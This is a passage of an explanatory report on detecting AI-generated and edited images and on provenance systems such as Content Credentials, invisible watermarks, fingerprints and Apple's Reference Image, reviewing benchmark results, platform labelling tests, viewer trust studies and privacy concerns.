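Many altered pictures are only partly synthetic. In inpainting, a user marks a region and a generator fills it. The team built a second detector that labels each pixel as original or generated, trained it on regions filled by the first version of Stable Diffusion, and tested it on regions filled by the second. It labelled 92.9% of pixels correctly, but the generated regions covered only 15% to 35% of each image, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 75%. A better measure is the share of generated pixels it found, which was 71.7%. Adding training images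 made by pasting pieces of the second version's fully generated images into real ones raised that share to 85.1%, and training directly on the second version's inpainting raised it to 96.9%.

Epstein and colleagues concluded that a regularly retrained detector could catch future generators with similar architectures, but that performance drops substantially when the architecture changes. In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 and processed the images to resemble files shared online. They added four generators at a time and tested on the next four. The best average accuracy was 85.3% and the best average AUC was 94.2%. Performance fell most sharply when the next group contained Stable Diffusion.

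These experiments follow detectors over time, so they come close to the evidence that the arms-race argument lacked. Detectors fell behind when a very different generator arrived, then largely caught up after one round of retraining. Retraining may not need much data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, trained a detector on only 320 images and got more than 80% accuracy on public test sets. Detectors remain vulnerable to a new generator until they are retrained, which may never happen if someone builds the generator privately and shares it with nobody.

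The near-perfect scores after retraining may also be somewhat inflated. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that a detector can learn differences in file format instead of signs of generation, and the paper's own detector was trained on generated images converted to the same JPEG format as the real ones. Epstein and colleagues did not describe such a step, and they tested their detector on clean crops.

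### Detectors on images that people share

Detectors have performed much worse in evaluations on images from actual posts. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 AI-generated images from posts on X between 2023 and 2025 to which users had attached corrective notes. They added an equal number of real images from posts with misleading captions. Three specialised detectors, published in 2024 and 2025, were 58% to 62% accurate.

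The detectors' results also worsened with newer images. A detector called RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39.3% of those from late 2025. B-Free, another of the three, fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. The rate of false alarms on real pictures hardly changed. Software assigned the labels and agreed with human checkers about nine times in ten, so some labels are wrong, but those errors alone would not produce such a decline. Chrysidis and colleagues did not retrain the detectors, so the figures show how quickly a detector's performance declines when it is not updated.

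*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, found through news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each image, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers avoided a possible source of bias by not using detectors to choose the images.

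The team reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted as real. Ten detectors that use only visual features scored between 50.5% and 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of them, which the team had built, averaged 95.0% on eight older benchmarks but 60.6% on this one. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of the photographs but caught only 22.8% of the AI images.

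A better threshold would not have been enough to fix this, because the detectors also ranked fakes above real images less reliably. The AUC of all ten was 7 to 45 points lower than on the older benchmarks. In Adobe's GLIDE result, by contrast, the ranking was perfect and only the threshold was wrong.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 79.2%, catching 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. These models rely partly on the rest of the post. When Yu and colleagues cropped away everything around the image, the models caught fewer fakes. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, the share they caught fell by 45 percentage points. The models can also use knowledge of events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because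 the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge is useful to a fact-checker, but it helps little with a picture of an unknown person in an ordinary room.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. The benchmark included 20 edited images with their originals, and for 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the systems told the two versions apart.

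Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors had missed, but combining detectors often did not improve accuracy. When the team paired a visual detector with a general model and counted an image as AI-generated if either one flagged it, balanced accuracy was higher than the general model's alone in only 35 of 80 pairings, because the false alarms also added up.

Both collections are skewed towards images that somebody noticed and documented. They may also be harder than a random sample of AI images, because people chose many of them to pass as evidence. Wang and colleagues warned about similar hand-picking, although the people posting these images were probably trying to convince viewers rather than a detector. Error rates also depend heavily on the source of the real images. B-Free wrongly flagged 27.8% of the real pictures from X but 3.1% of the photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench*,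 many of which came with photographers' credits or editorial records.

Detectors have continued to improve. *Learning Continuous Source Responses* presents a detector trained to estimate the proportions in blends of real and generated images. Although all the generated images used in training came from one 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, the detector averaged 89.7% balanced accuracy on ten public benchmarks, compared with 84.5% for the best of nine rivals. However, several other detectors did well on public benchmarks and then failed on circulating images. CO-SPY, for example, was 98% accurate in the *DetectZoo* comparison but had a balanced accuracy of 53.5% in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

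Researchers are also training detectors to handle distorted images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of distortion. The organisers scored entries by AUC because it needs no threshold, but AUC does not measure calibration. Robust detection can require a lot of computation. One team combined two networks with a total of 14 billion parameters and processed about 2.2 images a second on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly 190,000 a day.

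### Adobe Stock and the case for the detector

*This World Photography Day, Adobe Research Maps How Trust Travels with a Photo* (Adobe Research, 2026) reports that detection work by Richard Zhang and collaborators has helped to monitor uploads to Adobe Stock, the company's image marketplace, where contributors must identify AI-generated content. It does not give an error rate or say what happens to flagged images. The only detector accuracy it gives is 99%, from the face-warping work of 2019.

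Detectors are better suited to screening marketplace submissions than to labelling pictures for the public. A marketplace can examine files as contributors submit them, before a social network has recompressed them. It can also look at many images from one person and ask for an explanation before acting. Many contributors who fail to label AI-generated images are probably careless rather than determined to defeat a forensic test.

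*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a social media platform that used a detector in a similar way. The platform scanned every post with more than 500 views and added up the results for each creator. It then showed new and occasional users less from creators who posted AI content excessively, except those with high engagement. The detector was 86.0% accurate on a public benchmark of realistic AI images. Adding up results across many posts makes individual mistakes matter less, unless the detector repeatedly misjudges one person's style. The platform judged the launch by user engagement, which rose slightly but does not measure how often the flags were right.

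Zhang told Adobe Research that researchers "still have an advantage" over forgers, because a forger has to get everything right while a detector needs to find only one flaw, such as inconsistent geometry, jumbled text or a tiny sampling mismatch. This argument holds for flaws that never occur in genuine pictures. Ordinary resizing also changes how an image is sampled, however, and real photographs contain odd reflections and unreadable signs. A detector that treated every oddity as proof would raise many false alarms.

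Zhang's argument also works best against a forger who gets one attempt. The 2019 warning, which Zhang co-wrote, assumes a forger who can keep trying. If a detector misses a share $q$ of a generator's images, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ images passes is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a detector misses only 1% of AI-generated images, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 images and 95% after 300. To know which image passed, the forger needs access to the detector or to one that behaves much like it. A public detection website provides that access. A private system like the one at Adobe Stock reveals far less, which is a good reason to keep it private. A forger wouldn't need this effort against the detector that caught 22.8% of the AI images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, since it missed more than three-quarters of them.

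The arms-race argument holds even if no forger tries to evade detection, because companies make their generators more realistic for paying customers and forgers benefit from each release. The detector in use on a particular day can miss the flaw in a fake, even though Zhang may well be right that every fake still contains one. The results from X suggest that a detector that isn't retrained will miss more fakes each year.

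Zhang also thinks the question "real or fake" is too broad. Increasing a photograph's resolution can generate many new pixels without really changing what it shows, while a small edit to a facial expression can change the photograph's meaning by altering very few pixels. In an Adobe survey of 2,000 creative professionals, 39% of the professional photographers used AI tools daily in their standard editing. A detector that correctly reported AI involvement would flag much of their honest work.

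Zhang would like both provenance and detection to recover the chain of operations behind an image, so that viewers can judge their overall effect. A provenance record can list those operations if each program recorded them, but a detector has to infer them from the pixels, which is much harder. The 2019 face-warping work did this to a small extent by partly undoing the edit, but it handled only one kind of edit.

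## Keeping provenance attached to images, 2020 to 2026

A Content Credential normally travels inside the image file, and many platforms remove it on upload. Collomosse and Parsons (2024) wrote in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* that all social media sites routinely did this at the time. John Collomosse leads research for the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe Research and is a professor at the University of Surrey. Viewers can't tell a photograph that lost its credential from one that never had one, so a missing credential is no evidence that an image is fake.

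Collomosse and Parsons proposed linking each image to its record in three ways at once, because each way fails differently. Signed metadata holds the whole record, and software can check it without a network connection, but anyone can delete or replace it. A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the picture and uses to find the same picture in a database. It isn't stored in the file, so nobody can delete it from there, but the matching is inexact. A watermark is an invisible signal in the pixels that can carry a short identifier for exactly one record. It can survive a platform's resizing and compression, but a determined attacker can remove it or copy it onto another picture.

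### From a stripped photograph back to its record

Suppose a photographer exports a picture from an editing program. The program signs the picture's provenance record, hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark, and stores online a copy of the record that contains the picture's fingerprint. The photographer then posts the picture to a platform that strips its metadata.

When a reader with a suitable browser extension comes across the picture, the extension reads the identifier from the watermark and looks it up in a public directory, which gives the address of the stored record. It downloads the record, computes a new fingerprint from the picture on the page, and compares it with the one in the record. If the two match, it shows the Content Credential beside the picture. Collomosse and Parsons built their directory on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no one party controls, so that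 no single company would have to hold all the records.

The fingerprint check guards against copied watermarks. Every browser must be able to read the watermark, so no secret key protects it, and it is too short to hold a digital signature. A forger could copy the watermark from a news agency's photograph onto a fake, and the extension would fetch the agency's genuine record. But the fake's fingerprint would not match the one in that record.

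The watermark also makes up for a weakness of fingerprints. With fingerprints alone, the extension would have to search a database for every picture that lacked metadata, which would be slow and could reveal what people were looking at.

A good fingerprint has to ignore resizing but react to edits. Otherwise a doctored copy that still carried the watermark would inherit the original's record. Collomosse and Parsons trained their fingerprinting network with the loss

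$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_{i \in B} \log \frac{d(\phi_i, \bar{\phi}_i)}{d(\phi_i, \bar{\phi}_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} d(\phi_i, \phi_j)}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of image $i$ in a training batch $B$, $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the fingerprint of a resized or otherwise degraded copy, and $d$ is a positive measure of similarity. The loss is low when an image's fingerprint is much closer to its own copy's than to those of other images. A second term with the opposite sign pushes the fingerprints of edited copies away. By 2024 Adobe was fingerprinting many millions of Firefly images a day.

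A forger can still remove both the metadata and the watermark. The extension then won't look for a record, although a fact-checker could run a fingerprint search by hand. The combination works well for recovering provenance after platforms process a file, but it is much less effective against someone who deliberately removes it.

### How well the watermark survives

Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023), in *TrustMark*, describe the watermark that Adobe later released as open source. They trained two networks together, an embedder to hide a string of bits in an image while keeping it nearly identical, and an extractor to recover the bits. Between embedding and extraction, they distorted each training image to imitate ordinary handling. They chose three geometric distortions and two non-geometric ones from a set of 18, which included JPEG compression, blurring, cropping and colour shifts.

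The training loss balances invisibility against readability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{quality} + \mathcal{L}_{recovery}$$

The team began with a low $\alpha$, so that the extractor first learned to find the bits, and then raised it to make the watermark harder to see. The embedder works only on images of 256 by 256 pixels. For a larger image $x$, the software shrinks it to $\bar{x}$, works out what the watermark $w$ would change there, and enlarges only that change before adding it to the original:

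$$y = x + \mathrm{enlarge}\big(E(\bar{x}, w) - \bar{x}\big)$$

The photograph itself therefore keeps its full detail. The table gives results on DIV2K, a varied collection of 900 high-quality photographs. The quality column is in decibels, and higher figures mean a less visible watermark. Collomosse and Parsons consider anything under 40 decibels typically unacceptable to creative professionals. Guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

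| Method | Image quality | Bits correct, clean image | Bits correct, distorted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark, tuned for quality | 42.4 dB | 100% | 95% |
| TrustMark, balanced | 40.2 dB | 99% | 97% |
| RoSteALS | 28.0 dB | 99% | 93% |
| RivaGAN | 41.1 dB | 96% | 78% |
| dwtDctSvd | 38.0 dB | 99% | 51% |

TrustMark is clearly the best of these, but even 95% accuracy may not be enough, since one wrong bit can spoil an identifier. Software can correct errors if some of the bits are set aside for redundancy. According to Collomosse and Parsons, correcting four errors in a 100-bit watermark takes 28 bits, which leaves 72, enough for about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ identifiers. But an accuracy of 95% means five errors on average, one more than this scheme can correct. The results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points for the quality version. Since no image can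 score above 100%, most distorted images probably came through nearly intact while a minority lost far too many bits to recover. The average therefore doesn't show how many photographs could be matched to their records.

The team also tested the watermark on the kinds of distortion it had used in training. That matters less than it did for Adobe's detectors, because a watermark's designer can find out what platforms do to pictures and train for it. But the cropping was very light, keeping 244 of every 256 pixels along a side, so the tests don't cover photographs that users cut in half.

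Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. Bui and colleagues added faint noise to watermarked images, adjusting it step by step until the extractor failed. About a third of the images withstood more than 3,000 steps. The team also built a watermark remover that cut the extractor's accuracy to 55% while leaving the picture very close to the original. Legitimate editing programs need such a tool because an edited picture needs a new record and watermark, but it is just as useful to forgers. Collomosse and Parsons accepted that people would strip and fake an open watermark, but they judged the risk limited and the benefit to adoption large. That judgment is reasonable if the aim is for watermarks to survive careless handling by platforms.

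Provenance records where a picture came from and what happened to it. Adobe's researchers have used the same tools for data attribution, which means working out which training images influenced a generated picture. Their EKILA project matched generated images to similar training images by fingerprint so that artists could be paid. ProMark instead put a different watermark on each group of training images and checked which watermarks reappeared in the generator's output, which is better evidence of influence than resemblance.

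### Comparing a picture with its original

Finding the record can also lead to the original picture, which makes edits much easier to detect. A detector that has only one image must infer from faint traces what the camera probably recorded. Software that also has the original can compare the two and only has to decide which differences matter. The comparison reveals even an edit that leaves no trace in the altered picture.

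Black, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Comparator*, built such a system at the University of Surrey and Adobe Research. It first searches a trusted database for the original. A second network aligns the two pictures by estimating how far each pixel has moved, then compares them and classifies the found picture as unedited, edited or a different picture. It also produces a heatmap of the edited areas. The team trained it on entries to a Photoshop contest on Reddit, in which hired workers had drawn boxes around the edits. They added compression, blur, padding and rotation to the images so that the system would learn to ignore these changes.

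In a database of 807 originals and two million other pictures, the search ranked the right original first for 92% of the edited pictures. That fell to 80% when the edited pictures had also been through the compression and other processing. The team then measured how well each method's heatmap overlapped the boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparator scored 0.55, while two methods that look at a single image scored 0.11 and 0.03. Subtracting one picture from the other scored only 0.15, because it also picks up harmless changes such as resizing or shifting, which alter pixels everywhere. The comparator may also have benefited from training on edits from the same Reddit forum as the test.

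It classed 11.5% of the edited and processed pictures as unedited, and 3.6% of the harmlessly processed ones as edited. At that rate, a platform that screened everything would still raise many false alarms. These would do less harm than a detector's false alarms, because a person can compare the two pictures to see whether anything has changed. A more serious limitation is the heatmap's seven-by-seven grid, which is too coarse to separate several small edits. The method also works only if somebody has put the original in the database, so it can't help with an image that a generator made from scratch.

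Apple has since offered a way to create that original at the moment of capture. Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, an optional mode for the iPhone 18 Pro models, in September 2026. The camera's sensor signs the raw data, and Apple's servers later turn it into a picture that nobody can alter. Viewers can compare this picture with the ordinary, editable photograph. The feature was not available in China at launch, and people in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

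In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS called the feature the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. Apple had briefed Gregory before the launch. Apple also runs a private AI model that scores whether the raw data appear to come from one of its sensors, so this provenance system includes a kind of detector. Gregory noted that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the model checks for photographs of a screen, an old way to get a genuine signature on a fake picture.

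### What the labels do for viewers

The largest experiment on provenance labels in the news is *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, from the University of Bergen. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw six illustrated article previews, three from a trusted outlet (in Britain, for example, BBC News) and three from a less trusted one (The Sun). The pictures had either nothing under them, the Content Credentials logo, a label with details such as the source, date and place, or a full panel that also covered verification and edits. The table shows how much each label raised ratings on seven-point scales, compared with no label.

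| Label | Clarity about the picture | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Source, date and place | 1.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Full panel | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Half a point of trust is a substantial gain, about half the difference between the trusted and less trusted outlets. But the labels in the experiment were prominent, and Trattner and colleagues noted that news organisations testing Content Credentials have preferred smaller, less detailed ones. The logo alone had the weakest effect, and in the United States it did not raise trust. According to Project Reynir (2025), the Norwegian provenance project that commissioned the Bergen study, earlier BBC research had found no further gain in trust beyond a medium amount of detail.

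The study measured whether people felt reassured, not whether they became better at spotting deception. It left out AI-generated images, and where real details were unavailable, the researchers filled the labels with invented or placeholder text. People still trusted the outlets more. This helps honest publishers, but it also suggests that a convincing label could make a dishonest publisher more believable.

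An earlier experiment came closer to testing judgement. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, including Adobe's Parsons, had 595 people in the US and Britain rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. Trattner and colleagues report that the labels helped people recognise manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. Provenance can evidently cause false alarms too, when viewers misread an accurate record.

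### What platforms do with the records

Platforms have been slow to show provenance labels to viewers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) described a test with a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, which carried a Content Credential identifying it as AI-made. All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to read. Several of the companies involved belong to the coalition behind the Content Credentials standard. OpenAI also put an invisible marker in its videos but did not release the tool for reading it, so the public could not use the marker to recover the credential's information.

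*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports a broader test, which IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* dates to March 2026. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since an audit the previous October, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools correctly. Some failures began with the generators. For example, Meta, which sits on the coalition's steering committee, did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI site.

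Indicator counted labels, while The Washington Post also checked whether the provenance records survived. A platform could read a record on upload, add its own "AI" label and then discard the record. The label would be useful, but viewers would have to trust the platform and could not inspect the image's history themselves, as Adobe had intended. Both tests used synthetic media, so they do not show how often platforms preserve the records of real photographs, which was Adobe's original purpose. The week before The Washington Post published its test, California's governor signed a law requiring large platforms to make provenance information conspicuously available, which may do more than voluntary promises have.

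### Privacy and exclusion

A provenance record detailed enough to help viewers can also endanger the person who made the image. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses production software that supports the C2PA standard because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs the software. Later she wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the record could identify her.

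Use of the standard is optional, and it allows anonymous signing and the redaction of sensitive details. These protections are real but limited, as the filmmaker's case shows. Her distributors had made the choice for her, and redaction would help only if she or the reporters knew that her name was in the metadata. Adobe's remedy for stripped metadata could add to the risk. If an online repository already held the full record, the watermark could still lead to her name after the metadata was deleted from her file. Repositories would need to store as little personal information as possible and honour later redactions.

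Apple's design avoids part of this problem by putting the same Apple signature on every reference image, and Gregory praised the company for not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. Exclusion is harder to prevent through design. The World Privacy Forum's worry that people will distrust pictures without records applies most to those who can't easily make such records, and the cheapest phone that takes Apple's reference images cost $1,199 at launch. A witness with an older phone may have equally truthful footage and no way to sign it. Making the records optional protects such people only as long as editors and viewers don't treat a missing record as a sign of fakery.

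The American Civil Liberties Union doubts that authentication schemes will be effective. Its case is strong when the aim is to stop determined deceivers, who can avoid or remove the marks, but weaker when a publisher wants to prove where its own photograph came from. The publisher can show the signed record on its own website, whatever social networks do to the copies. The BBC has done this with a small number of articles.
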